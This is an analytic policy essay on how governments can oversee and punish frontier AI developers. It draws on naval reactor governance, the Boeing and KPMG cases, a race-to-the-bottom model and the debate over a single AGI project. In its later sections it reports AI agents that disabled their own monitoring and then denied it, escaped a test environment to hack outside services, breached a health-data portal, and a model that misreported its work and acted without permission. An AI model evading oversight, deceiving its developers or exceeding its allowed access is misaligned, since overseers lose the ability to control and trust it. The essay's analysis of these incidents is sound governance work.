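Hyman Rickover, a Navy engineer, ran the US naval nuclear propulsion programme from 1949 to 1982. An executive order then set out how it would work without him, and Congress later made the arrangement permanent. The director serves for eight years, much longer than most senior officials, and so is likely to still be in office when the effects of an early decision appear.

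The director also has technical authority over the contractors, so they cannot decide on their own that a cheaper weld is good enough. The programme's own engineers check the contractors' designs, and its representatives at the laboratories and shipyards report to headquarters.

The same office is responsible for a reactor from research and construction through crew training and repairs to disposal, so it cannot approve a poor design and leave someone else to deal with the consequences. The office both promotes and regulates reactors, an arrangement that worked badly at the Atomic Energy Commission. But the Navy bears the risks itself, because its sailors sleep near the reactor and a serious accident could close foreign ports to its ships.

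The programme is also open to some outside scrutiny despite its secrecy. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews new designs but cannot reject them. The Navy publishes yearly figures on radiation exposure and on radioactivity in harbours, and the Environmental Protection Agency has taken its own samples, so the public can check some of the results without seeing the designs.

The Soviet navy's reactors were also secret and had a single customer. In 1961 a coolant failure on the submarine K-19 killed eight men within weeks, and in 1985 an explosion during refuelling near Vladivostok killed ten. Secrecy helped the authorities hide both accidents for years. The American safety record must therefore owe more to how Naval Reactors worked than to secrecy or the lack of competition.

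### What an AI programme could copy

Congress could easily give the head of an AI programme an eight-year term, but after *Trump v. Slaughter* it probably could not stop a president from cutting that term short. Rickover's job security came largely from his allies in Congress and his results, and a new AI director would start without either.

Technical authority would be more useful, but it requires government engineers who know enough to contradict the developers, and AI companies pay such people far more than the government does. METR's staff inside Anthropic already resemble the Navy's representatives in some ways, but they cannot stop a training run. The Defense Department could demand that power over models built for classified use, but it buys too small a share of the developers' commercial work to demand it over commercial models.

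One office could also be responsible for a model from training to withdrawal. But it would lose control of the model if someone stole or published the weights, a problem the Navy does not have with reactors.

The Navy's pace is the hardest thing to copy. The Navy tested early reactor designs in prototypes on land and keeps a proven design in service for decades, whereas AI developers replace their models within months. Reactor engineers can also measure temperature and radiation. Without an equally reliable measure of whether a model is under control, even a powerful director would rely on judgement.

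### Seven safety features for a government project

Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts in AI safety and governance about how to make a single government-run project safer, without arguing for or against creating one. She proposes seven features:

- **Reporting:** Technical staff report dangerous abilities to the project's leaders and have protected ways to dissent.
- **Pauses:** Development stops when a model crosses a set risk threshold, and staff can also call an emergency halt.
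- **A board:** Technical experts hold legal power to approve or reject major steps.
- **Audit and risk monitoring:** Internal auditors examine how the project manages risk, and a separate team estimates the probability of catastrophe.
- **A geopolitics division:** Specialists follow rival countries' progress and plan for crises such as theft of the weights.
- **A verification project:** Engineers develop ways to check whether countries are obeying an agreement to limit AI.
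- **A plan for automated research:** The board limits what AI systems may do when they help to build their successors.

Under her plan, even a junior engineer could halt a training run through a designated colleague, but a longer halt would need approval from more senior staff. Before training starts, and again at later stages, staff would have to convince a supermajority of the board that continuing was safe. A single project could set one threshold for pausing without worrying that a less careful American company would overtake it.

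Dissenters would take a dispute to a small panel, ideally outside their own chain of command, as staff at nuclear regulators can. Someone else could argue their case so that their names stay secret. This is better than a suggestion box because the panel has to reach a decision, which the dissenter can appeal.

Most of these features still rely on people inside the project, and a president could probably dismiss board members who voted to stop it. The project could reduce its reliance on insiders by publishing results, as the Navy does. Without revealing how to build the model, it could report how many accidents and emergency halts it had, how long each halt lasted and how often the panel sided with a dissenter.

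## Whether a government can punish a supplier it cannot replace

Good oversight can show that a company has been careless, but the company may still escape punishment if the government depends on it. A penalty deters a company only if it expects the government to impose it. Government suppliers usually fear losing their contracts most. Ending them also hurts the government, which has to find someone else to do the work.

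### What a suspension costs

Suppose a government needs 100 units of work a year and divides them equally among its suppliers, each of which could quickly raise its output by a quarter. If there are five suppliers and the government suspends one, it loses 20 units, which the other four can replace by doing five more each. If there are only two, it loses 50 units and the other supplier can add only 12.5, leaving the government 37.5 units short. If each missing unit costs the government $10 million, suspending a supplier costs it nothing when there are five and $375 million when there are two.

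More generally, with *n* equal suppliers, each survivor has to grow by 1/(*n* − 1) to fill the gap:

| Suppliers before the suspension | Work lost | Growth each survivor needs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 25% |
| 4 | 25% | 33% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 100% |

Suppliers can also estimate how likely the government is to go through with a suspension. Suppose skipping some safety work would save a company $50 million, and a suspension would cost it $200 million. If the company puts the chance of suspension at one in two, skipping the work would cost it $100 million on average, so it does the work. If it puts the chance at one in ten, the average cost is $20 million, so it skips the work, even though the penalty in the contract is the same.

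A government might still accept a large loss once, to convince its other suppliers that it is serious. It can also fine a company, prosecute managers or restrict a single product without needing a replacement supplier.

### Boeing's launch suspension

In 1998 the US Air Force awarded contracts for 28 satellite launches. Boeing won 19 with low prices, and Lockheed Martin won the rest. Boeing had more than 22,000 pages of Lockheed's documents at the time, and the government later alleged that Boeing had used some of them to win, according to the Department of Justice's *Boeing to Pay United States Record $615 Million to Resolve Fraud Allegations* (2006). Boeing admitted in 1999 to having a few relatively insignificant documents, and little happened. In November 2001, during a lawsuit against Boeing, Lockheed discovered that there were more and told the government.

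On 24 July 2003 the Air Force suspended three Boeing units from new government contracts. It also moved seven launches from Boeing to Lockheed, which left Boeing with 12 and Lockheed with 14, and disqualified Boeing from three more launches, according to the U.S. Air Force's *AF announces Boeing inquiry results* (2003). CBS News' *Boeing Tentatively Settles For $615M* valued the launches Boeing lost at about $1 billion.

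The Air Force made its first exception to Boeing's suspension within ten weeks. On 30 September 2003 it hired Boeing to launch a spy satellite from California because Lockheed had no launch pad there (The Seattle Times' *Boeing snares Air Force deal despite ongoing suspension* (2003)). Furniss reported another exception that year, a $56.7 million contract extension for launching GPS navigation satellites. In August 2004 the Air Force again cited national security when it paid Boeing $54 million to launch GPS satellites on four more rockets, according to Satellite Today's *Boeing Wins $54 Million USAF Launch Contract* (2004).

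These exceptions are good evidence that punishment depends on whether the government has another supplier, because the company, the offence and the customer were the same throughout. The Air Force moved work to Lockheed except where only Boeing could do it. It had allowed Lockheed to upgrade a pad in California, but the first Atlas V did not fly from there until March 2008, three years after the suspension ended.

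The case also shows that a government with only two suppliers can punish one of them severely. The Air Force had expected the suspension to last two or three months, but it lasted 20, the longest for any major defence contractor up to then. The suspension cost the government money, because launch prices had risen by the time it moved the seven launches.

According to Jablonski's *Air Force lifts Boeing suspension*, the Air Force lifted the suspension in March 2005 on the condition that Boeing accept an outside compliance officer, a retired general who reported to the Air Force, and not bill the government for its legal costs. Peter Teets, the acting secretary of the Air Force, welcomed the return to two launch systems. Government policy required two families of rockets, so the Air Force could suspend Boeing temporarily but could hardly have banned it permanently. Two months later, Boeing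 and Lockheed announced the United Launch Alliance, which would leave the government with no other company to move launches to.

In June 2006 Boeing agreed to pay $615 million to settle this matter and a separate scandal over its hiring of an Air Force official. Prosecutors did not charge the company. *Statement of Deputy Attorney General Paul J. McNulty before the Senate Committee* lists the official reasons, including Boeing's cooperation, its dismissal of the people responsible and its better compliance programme. McNulty also told the senators that the contracts were critical to national security and "cannot practicably be terminated". He said this mainly to explain the size of the civil settlement, but added that such issues had also been a factor in the decision on criminal charges.

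### The 737 MAX

Congress requires the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to delegate some of its checks on new airliners to manufacturers, whose employees then act on the agency's behalf. These employees may have to report a problem that will delay an aircraft their employer wants to sell. Investigators for a House committee found several cases in which Boeing's representatives had kept relevant information about the 737 MAX from the FAA, according to Business Jet Traveler. In one case, a representative raised concerns inside the company in 2016 but did not pass them on to the FAA.

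The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after a MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. Another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, in *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), blamed the 737 MAX crashes on faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". These findings do not show that mergers in the defence industry caused the crashes. Competition also contributed to the pressure on Boeing's engineers. The company launched the MAX in a hurry in 2011 because its customers were turning to a more efficient aircraft from Airbus.

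The criminal case lasted almost five years. The sums below are those FlightGlobal reported.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | The Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA but deferred the prosecution. Boeing agreed to pay a $243.6 million penalty, $1.77 billion to airlines and $500 million to victims' families. |
| January 2024 | A panel blew out of a MAX in flight, two days before the agreement was due to expire. |
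| May 2024 | The department found that Boeing had broken the agreement. |
| July 2024 | Boeing agreed to plead guilty and accept an independent monitor for three years. |
| December 2024 | Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal, partly because Boeing could veto the choice of monitor. |
| May 2025 | The department agreed not to prosecute. Boeing agreed to pay another $243.6 million penalty and $444.5 million to families, and to spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality. |
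| November 2025 | O'Connor dismissed the case at the department's request. |

According to PubKGroup, the Justice Department did not require a monitor for Boeing in 2021 because it blamed a few individuals rather than the whole company. By 2024 that view looked too generous. *Boeing finalizes 737 MAX guilty plea deal, US outlines reasons* (Shepardson, Lampert and Prentice, 2024) reported the department's finding that executives had prioritized moving aircraft through the factories over doing the work in the proper order, which made defects more likely.

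Prosecutors explained their final decision in the Department of Justice's *Government Status Report and Consent Motion to Continue the Motions in Limine* (2025). They wanted to avoid the uncertainty of a trial and get immediate benefits from Boeing. They thought the company's compliance had improved, and noted that the FAA now had many full-time inspectors in Boeing's factories. Relatives and lawyers of more than 110 victims supported the agreement or some other settlement, or did not oppose one. Other families wanted a trial.

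O'Connor found some of this unconvincing. In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025), he called the supposed risk of losing at trial "unserious" because Boeing's chief executive had signed a confession. He also objected that Boeing would now choose its own compliance consultant, and concluded that the agreement failed to secure the accountability needed for passengers' safety. But he could not refuse to dismiss the case just because he disagreed with the prosecutors. An appeals court rejected the families' challenge in March 2026, and Curley's *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) reported in May that the court would not reconsider.

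The government's need for Boeing's military aircraft may have helped the company in 2025, but the evidence is circumstantial. Experts cited by Fortune (2025) said a conviction could have jeopardised Boeing's status as a federal contractor, and its defence division brought in about a third of its revenue. The official reasons for the outcome do not mention the need for its aircraft, however, and the Justice Department had been ready to convict Boeing in 2024. A conviction would not necessarily have ended Boeing's military work. After the 2024 plea, the company began talks with the Defense Department about keeping its contracts. In 2008 the department's supply agency had ruled that the German company Siemens could keep its government work after pleading guilty to breaking anti-corruption law (Fortune's *Boeing’s guilty plea to criminal charge means it now needs a Pentagon* (2024)).

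The FAA hurt Boeing far more than the prosecutors did. It grounded the MAX for 20 months from March 2019, which cost the company about $20 billion, and in January 2024 it capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month. Airbus's factories were already booked for years, so it could not have replaced Boeing, but airlines could fly older aircraft for a while. A regulator can therefore punish an irreplaceable company if customers can do without one of the company's products for a time. But the FAA was slow to use this power, and grounded the MAX only after China, the European Union and many other governments had done so.

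### KPMG and the four remaining audit firms

The accounting firm KPMG had sold wealthy clients tax shelters that created at least $11 billion in false losses and cost the government at least $2.5 billion in unpaid taxes. In August 2005 prosecutors decided not to indict the firm. They filed a criminal charge but agreed to drop it if KPMG paid $456 million, closed part of its tax business and accepted a monitor for three years. A judge dismissed the charge in January 2007.

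The prosecutors had recently seen how badly an indictment could damage a firm. In March 2002 the Justice Department indicted another large accounting firm, Arthur Andersen, for destroying documents about its client Enron. Clients left before the trial started, and by the end of August the firm, which had employed about 28,000 people in the United States, had stopped auditing public companies. By the time the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in May 2005, almost nothing was left of the firm.

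Andersen's collapse left four firms able to audit the largest companies. A company often had fewer to choose from, because the law bars auditors from selling their clients many kinds of consulting. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales defended the KPMG agreement by saying that convicting an organisation can hurt innocent workers and even the national economy. He did not say that three audit firms would be too few, and KPMG had also admitted wrongdoing, so the number of firms was probably one reason among several.

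Of all these officials, Gonzales came closest to admitting that a company was too important to convict. KPMG made no weapons, so a government can depend on a company without treating it as a national security asset. Leniency did not prevent later misconduct. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges that included using stolen information about which of its audits a regulator planned to inspect. But one later offence, by different people, is weak evidence that the agreement made the firm careless.

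### How quickly an agency can replace a model

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered US federal agencies a year of access to their models for $1, and Google charged 47 cents. At those prices an agency can easily try several models. Switching is harder once staff have built their work around one model. The agency has to test each application again, because a prompt that worked with the old model may produce errors with the new one. On classified networks, the new developer also needs security approval.

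The Defense Department's break with Anthropic is the best evidence of how long replacing a supplier takes. The department moved about 90% of its classified work to other models in roughly seven months, much faster than Lockheed could prepare a launch pad. But it already had agreements with three other developers. Bringing in a new one could take much longer, since vetting Anthropic for its top-secret clearance took 18 months.

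Removing Anthropic also made punishing another supplier more disruptive, because it left the department with three suppliers instead of four. If suppliers had equal shares, suspending one of three would require the other two to grow by half, while suspending one of four would require the other three to grow by a third. Capacity is a smaller problem for AI than for rockets, because the military uses only a small share of the computing power that developers sell. The greater danger is that none of the remaining models does a particular job well enough.

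The speed of AI development also gives the government leverage. Boeing's suspension lasted 20 months, but rockets change slowly, so the company could come back with much the same product. A frontier developer might release several generations of models in that time, and its rivals would be learning from the government work it had lost. Even a three-month suspension could therefore worry a developer a good deal, and an agency might manage for that long with its other suppliers.

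### The response to OpenAI's incidents

By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In June one of these agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By November the government was planning a crackdown on AI, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). New rules might deter another breach, but governments rarely apply new penalties retroactively.

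In the United States, the White House was working with developers on safety measures by August. OpenAI took some of the firmest steps itself. It explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Anthropic, by contrast, received a supply-chain-risk designation for refusing a contract term. The Defense Department had other suppliers in both cases, so having alternatives makes it feasible to punish a supplier but doesn't determine what the government punishes.

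Governments do have some penalties available under existing law.

| Law | Largest penalty | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law | $1 million per violation | Punishes a failure to report an incident or follow the company's own safety plan, rather than the incident itself |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026 |
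| Australia's Privacy Act | The highest of A$50 million, three times the benefit gained or 30% of revenue during the breach | Applies only to a serious interference with personal information |
| US federal purchasing rules | Exclusion from new contracts, normally for up to three years | Agencies may exclude a company to protect the government but not to punish it, and can make exceptions |

A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, so California's $1 million fine would matter mainly for the publicity. The European maximum for the same company would be $600 million. Prosecutors could also try computer crime laws, but these generally require that someone intended the unauthorised access, which is hard to prove when a software agent acted without being asked.

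California's law may not even have required a report of the Medicare breach. A model escaping control counts as a "critical safety incident" if it causes death or injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. That is closer to what OpenAI described on 20 October, when it said two of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring and one had then falsely denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, so it could argue that the risk was not great enough to count.

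There is a reasonable case for leniency. The public knows about many of these incidents because OpenAI published them, and a heavy fine for each one would discourage other developers from disclosing theirs. Aviation regulators have dealt with the same problem for decades. A US pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

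Regulators could treat AI developers similarly, with leniency for incidents a company reports promptly and a fine for each day it stays silent. OpenAI would then have had a strong reason to tell Australia about the breach in June. The threat would also be credible, because a government can fine a company and keep using its models.

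## How the number of developers affects safety effort

A government with several suppliers can punish one and still buy from the others, which is a good reason to want many developers. The usual reason to want fewer is that developers put less effort into safety when they fear losing to each other. How much less depends on other factors as well as the number of developers.

### A model of the race

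Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, put this argument into mathematical form. In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Precautions slow a team down, the fastest team wins, and the winner's precautions determine the chance of a disaster. The model uses five quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
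- *µ* is the highest possible capability. When it is large, skill matters much more than shortcuts.
- *s* is a team's level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (no risk).
- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At 0 it does not care who wins. At 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. If one team has a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.8, and a weaker team has 0.6 and 0.3, the weaker team wins by 0.3 to 0.1, and its AI has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, 1 − *e* if a rival wins and its AI is safe, and 0 if any team's AI causes a disaster.

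Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. In the simplest version, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. But if it wins, which happens one time in *n*, a disaster is more likely by ε. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

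(ε/µ) × *s* × *e* = ε/*n*, so *s* = µ/(*en*)

The risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least *en*, because safety cannot exceed 1. Risk rises with the number of teams because each team is less likely to win, and therefore less likely to face the consequences of its own shortcuts.

In a second version, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. Stronger teams take more precautions because they can afford to, and a team with capability *x* chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Writing *K* for *en* − *e* + 1, the risk is:

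1 − µ*n*/((*n* + 1)*K*) if µ is less than *K*

*K*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)µⁿ) otherwise

In the third version, everyone knows everyone's capability, and only the gap between the top two teams matters. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the second team can overtake it only by going below 0.2, which would give it a payoff of just under 0.2. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × (1 − 0.5), which is also 0.2, so the second team has no reason to try. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the second team could win with nearly 0.4, which beats the 0.3 it would get by losing. The leader's safety level is therefore its lead divided by *e*, up to 1. Averaged over every possible lead, the risk when µ is at least *e* is:

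1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)µⁿ)

### Two teams compared with five

These formulas give the following risks of disaster when enmity is 0.5.

| What teams know | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 5 | Five teams, µ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

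When shortcuts matter a lot (µ = 1), five teams are more dangerous than two in every version of the model. When skill matters more (µ = 5), the risk is much lower, and five teams can be safer than two if each knows only its own capability. This reversal happens when µ is above about 3.8 with enmity at 0.5, or above about 7.3 with enmity at 1. In this version, only weak teams take large risks, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

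The exception probably doesn't help much with frontier AI. Developers know a good deal about each other's capabilities because they publish benchmark scores and outsiders rank their models. This is closer to the third version, in which extra teams always add risk. But developers keep their unreleased models secret, so the real situation lies somewhere between the third version and the exception.

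More information about capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous, and the risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Among five teams with µ = 5, the risk rises from 1.3% to 22% when they learn each other's capabilities, because a leader that knows a rival is close cuts its precautions. But at µ = 1, teams that know every team's capability are slightly safer than teams that know only their own. The model gives some support to keeping AI capabilities secret. That support does not extend to secrecy about safety tests, because customers and regulators need the results to reward caution.

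Enmity can matter as much as the number of teams. In the simplest version of the model, the risk depends on enmity (*e*) multiplied by the number of teams (*n*), so a merger that reduced four teams to two but doubled enmity from 0.5 to 1 would not change the risk. A government that treated AI as a contest for national survival could cause both changes by merging its own developers and making it seem more important to beat China's.

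The model is more useful for showing which conditions make an extra competitor dangerous than for its percentages. Those are not forecasts, since nobody can measure µ or *e* for real companies.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, only the fear of a disaster makes a team careful. Companies in most industries also worry about customers, courts and regulators. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) asked why drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety, though they also gain from reaching the market quickly. They answered that established companies lose sales and face lawsuits and fines if their products are unsafe, so the law and the market together set a minimum standard.

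All three worked at OpenAI at the time, and they thought these pressures were weaker for AI. Customers cannot easily tell how safe a model is, and even its developer may not know. Many of the people it could harm never chose to use it. Liability is also a weaker deterrent to catastrophes, because a company cannot pay more than it has. A developer worth $50 billion that caused $500 billion of damage could pay for at most a tenth of it. The race model may therefore be a poor guide to ordinary product faults, which lawsuits can deter, but a better guide to the disasters it was designed to study.

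The model also assumes a race with one finish line and a large prize for coming first. Askell and colleagues point out that companies sometimes do better by entering a market late, since they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. AI development could also be a race that never ends. Falling behind for one release would then matter less than losing the only race, though companies would still hurry if their rivals were close.

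Developers can also learn about safety from each other. When one publishes a new test or explains an accident, the others can avoid the same mistake, and more developers may produce more of these lessons. The model leaves out this benefit. It also treats all teams alike, so it cannot represent a US law that restrains American developers but not Chinese ones.

### When caution pays

Askell and colleagues use a simple game to show when companies would choose to be careful. Suppose two developers can each be cautious or hurry. These invented numbers are the payoffs to one of them:

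| | The rival is cautious | The rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **Be cautious** | 10 | 2 |
| **Hurry** | 12 | 4 |

Each developer does better by hurrying, whatever the other does. But if both hurry they get 4 each, when they could have had 10.

Now suppose that customers avoid a hasty developer when a cautious one is available, which reduces the 12 to 7. If *p* is the chance that the rival will be cautious, caution pays when:

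10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) > 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*)

This is true whenever *p* is above 0.4, so a developer that trusts its rival even moderately should now be cautious. Askell and colleagues identify five changes that encourage caution. Developers can trust each other more (a higher *p*), gain more when all are cautious (the 10), lose less by being cautious alone (the 2), gain less by hurrying alone (the 12), or suffer more when everyone hurries (the 4).

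A monopolist would not have to race a rival or worry about losing customers to one, so its safety effort would depend on the law, its fear of accidents and its managers' consciences.

The more rivals a developer has, the harder it is to trust that all of them will be cautious. If each rival is 80% likely to be cautious, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are is 80% with one rival but 0.8⁴, or 41%, with four. So where a single hasty company can lead the others to abandon restraint, a larger industry needs more reliable customers, laws or promises to stay careful. Developers could make such promises to each other, as far as antitrust law allows.

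### One Western project or several

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the most useful way to change the number of teams was to encourage them to merge. The most complete merger possible in the West would be a *centralised project*, a single national or allied effort to build advanced AI in place of several competing developers. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, examines whether this would be a good idea. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

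If Western companies merged into one project, they would no longer race each other, but the benefit might be smaller than it looks. Teams inside one project can still compete for resources and credit. Governments could also restrain the companies through regulation without merging them. And a merger would end the competitive checks on safety along with the pressure to hurry.

The effect on the race with China is even harder to predict. A single project could combine the computing power of several companies and build a larger lead, which it could later use to pause development. Moving faster now might therefore allow more caution when the models become most dangerous. But a large project could also be slow and bureaucratic, and fewer independent groups might produce fewer new ideas. China might respond by merging its own developers, or even try to slow the United States down, for example by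 blockading Taiwan. Even with a lead, a government that had created the project to beat China might find it politically difficult to pause just when China was catching up.

A single project would be easier to secure in some ways, since it would have fewer systems to defend, more money and better help from the government. But it would also be a more valuable target, so foreign spies might attack it earlier and harder. If the project were very large, it would have many employees and buildings, each a possible way in. Forethought expects centralisation to protect models better against weaker thieves than against China, which would have both the skill and a stronger motive to steal them.

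The main argument against a single project is that it would concentrate power. Companies that sell competing models have to offer good ones at reasonable prices, whereas a single project could keep its best models for itself and the government. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise to notice wrongdoing. In the worst case, a small group could build models that were secretly loyal to it and use them to seize power. Rival projects would make this harder because some would have comparable models and a reason to expose the plot.

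A government could try to prevent these dangers by, for example, letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, or limiting the project's right to lobby politicians. But these protections would depend on policy, and a project that became powerful enough could ignore them, whereas a company cannot abolish its strong rivals in the same way.

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralising AI development would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They stress that they are very unsure, and their firmest advice is that nobody should be confident centralising would help. They would rather work on measures that make AI safer whether there is one project or several.

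Supporters of a single project can reasonably reply that the argument for several projects assumes governments can limit the damage from racing, and two years later Congress had still not passed a law that would do this. If it never does, the fair comparison is between one project and several poorly regulated companies.

Supporters of a single project can also argue that thieves need only find the least secure developer. If each of five developers had an independent 10% chance of losing a dangerous model to theft, the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A single project would be the worse choice only if its risk were more than about four times that of each developer. Spies might well try much harder against a single project, but four times is a wide margin. But a government can also require better security from several companies without merging them.

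A third reply is that power is already concentrated in a few companies run by unelected executives, and a public project would at least answer to elected officials. This is much less reassuring if the worry is that those officials would misuse AI. With several developers, a government that wanted to misuse AI would need more people to cooperate, and the dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department shows that some might refuse while others might quickly agree.

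The choice between one project and several therefore depends partly on which disaster seems more likely. People who mainly fear that developers will lose control of AI have more reason to accept a merger, if it slows development, while those who mainly fear a government or company with too much power have a strong reason to oppose it.

### OpenAI's pauses and its cancelled release

In 2026 OpenAI twice stopped some of its most important work even though it had close competitors. The race model predicts that a developer in that position will cut its precautions.

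The first pause came after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune (2026). According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped research in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, then gradually resumed it under stricter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it announced these measures on 18 August.

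The slowdown was only partial, since smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. But OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. This trade-off is close to the one in the race model, where a team gives up speed for safety.

During the second pause, in late September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help, but did worse than its predecessor in two areas of alignment. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using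 outside tools when that might be unsafe. Zeff called this a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety.

OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. That month, the company acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

A company that cared only about staying ahead would presumably have released GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI didn't, and it didn't wait for its competitors to stop first, even though its chief executive, Sam Altman, had raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause at a staff meeting, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). OpenAI's decision is evidence against the simplest version of the race argument, which holds that a company with close rivals can't be cautious on its own.

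Events before July fit the race argument better. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every training run in which models used tools. It expanded the monitoring only after its models had attacked other companies. Competition may have encouraged OpenAI to spend too little on containment, though the company may also have underestimated the danger. Askell and colleagues note that a company can neglect safety without deciding to.

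OpenAI's written policy also allows for a race to the bottom. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company may adjust its safety requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the danger has changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly. These conditions make a quick or secret retreat harder, but one careless competitor could still lead OpenAI to lower its standards.

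### Why these cases do not settle the question

OpenAI had several reasons to be careful that the race model omits. Its models had just damaged its reputation, and researchers were resigning. It announced the cancelled release the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when companies faced new pressure over the misuse of their models, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The company was also short of computing power, so pausing some training may have been a smaller sacrifice than it seemed. Siddiqui reported in September that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

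GPT-6.1 Astra's faults, which included lying about its work and acting without permission, would have troubled customers as well as safety researchers, so competition for customers may have given OpenAI a reason to hold the model back. If so, the decision is much weaker evidence of restraint than cancelling a popular model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

The public also hears about only some decisions. A developer that cancels a risky model can gain credit by announcing it, while one that shortens its tests to beat a rival has good reason not to disclose it. The known cases could therefore make the industry look more careful than it is. But companies may also delay models for safety reasons without saying so, which could make the industry look less careful than it is.

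These cases don't show what OpenAI would have done with fewer competitors, because the number of leading American developers stayed about the same while OpenAI's behaviour changed. With fewer competitors, it might have paused for longer because it would have had less to lose, or not paused at all because customers would have had nowhere else to go.

A better test would use many releases from several companies. For each release, researchers could record how long the developer tested the model after training it, which problems it found and fixed, and how close its nearest competitor was. If developers regularly tested for less time when a rival was close, the race argument would be much stronger. Researchers would also need records of the models that companies cancelled, or they would miss the most cautious decisions. However, developers keep most of this information secret, and longer testing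 is not always better.

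## Whether fewer firms are easier to supervise

Suppose a safety agency has 60 inspectors. If it supervises five AI developers, it can assign 12 to each. If mergers leave only three, it can assign 20 to each. *Consolidation*, a fall in the number of independent firms, would then let the agency give each developer two-thirds more attention. But the agency also learns about each developer by comparing it with the others, and it would have only two others to compare it with instead of four.

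To see what this costs, suppose the agency scores developers on how well they control their models. Equally careful developers still get different scores because of luck and differences in their products, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the scores vary independently, the standard error of the comparators' average, roughly its typical error, is:

Four comparators: 10/√4 = 5 points

Two comparators: 10/√2 ≈ 7.1 points

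Reducing the number of comparators from four to two raises the standard error of the benchmark by about 41%. The effect on the agency's verdict is smaller, because luck also affects the score of the developer it is judging. The combined standard error rises by about 10%, from 11.2 points to 12.2.

With fewer firms, the agency has more trouble telling whether a score is unusual. Suppose a developer scores 20 points below the average of its peers. If scores follow a bell curve and the agency knows from experience that the standard deviation is 10 points, a developer as careful as its peers would score that low about 4% of the time with four peers and 5% with two. If the agency has to estimate the 10-point figure from the peers' own scores, those chances rise to about 9% and 17%, because it can learn very little from two companies about how much careful companies differ.

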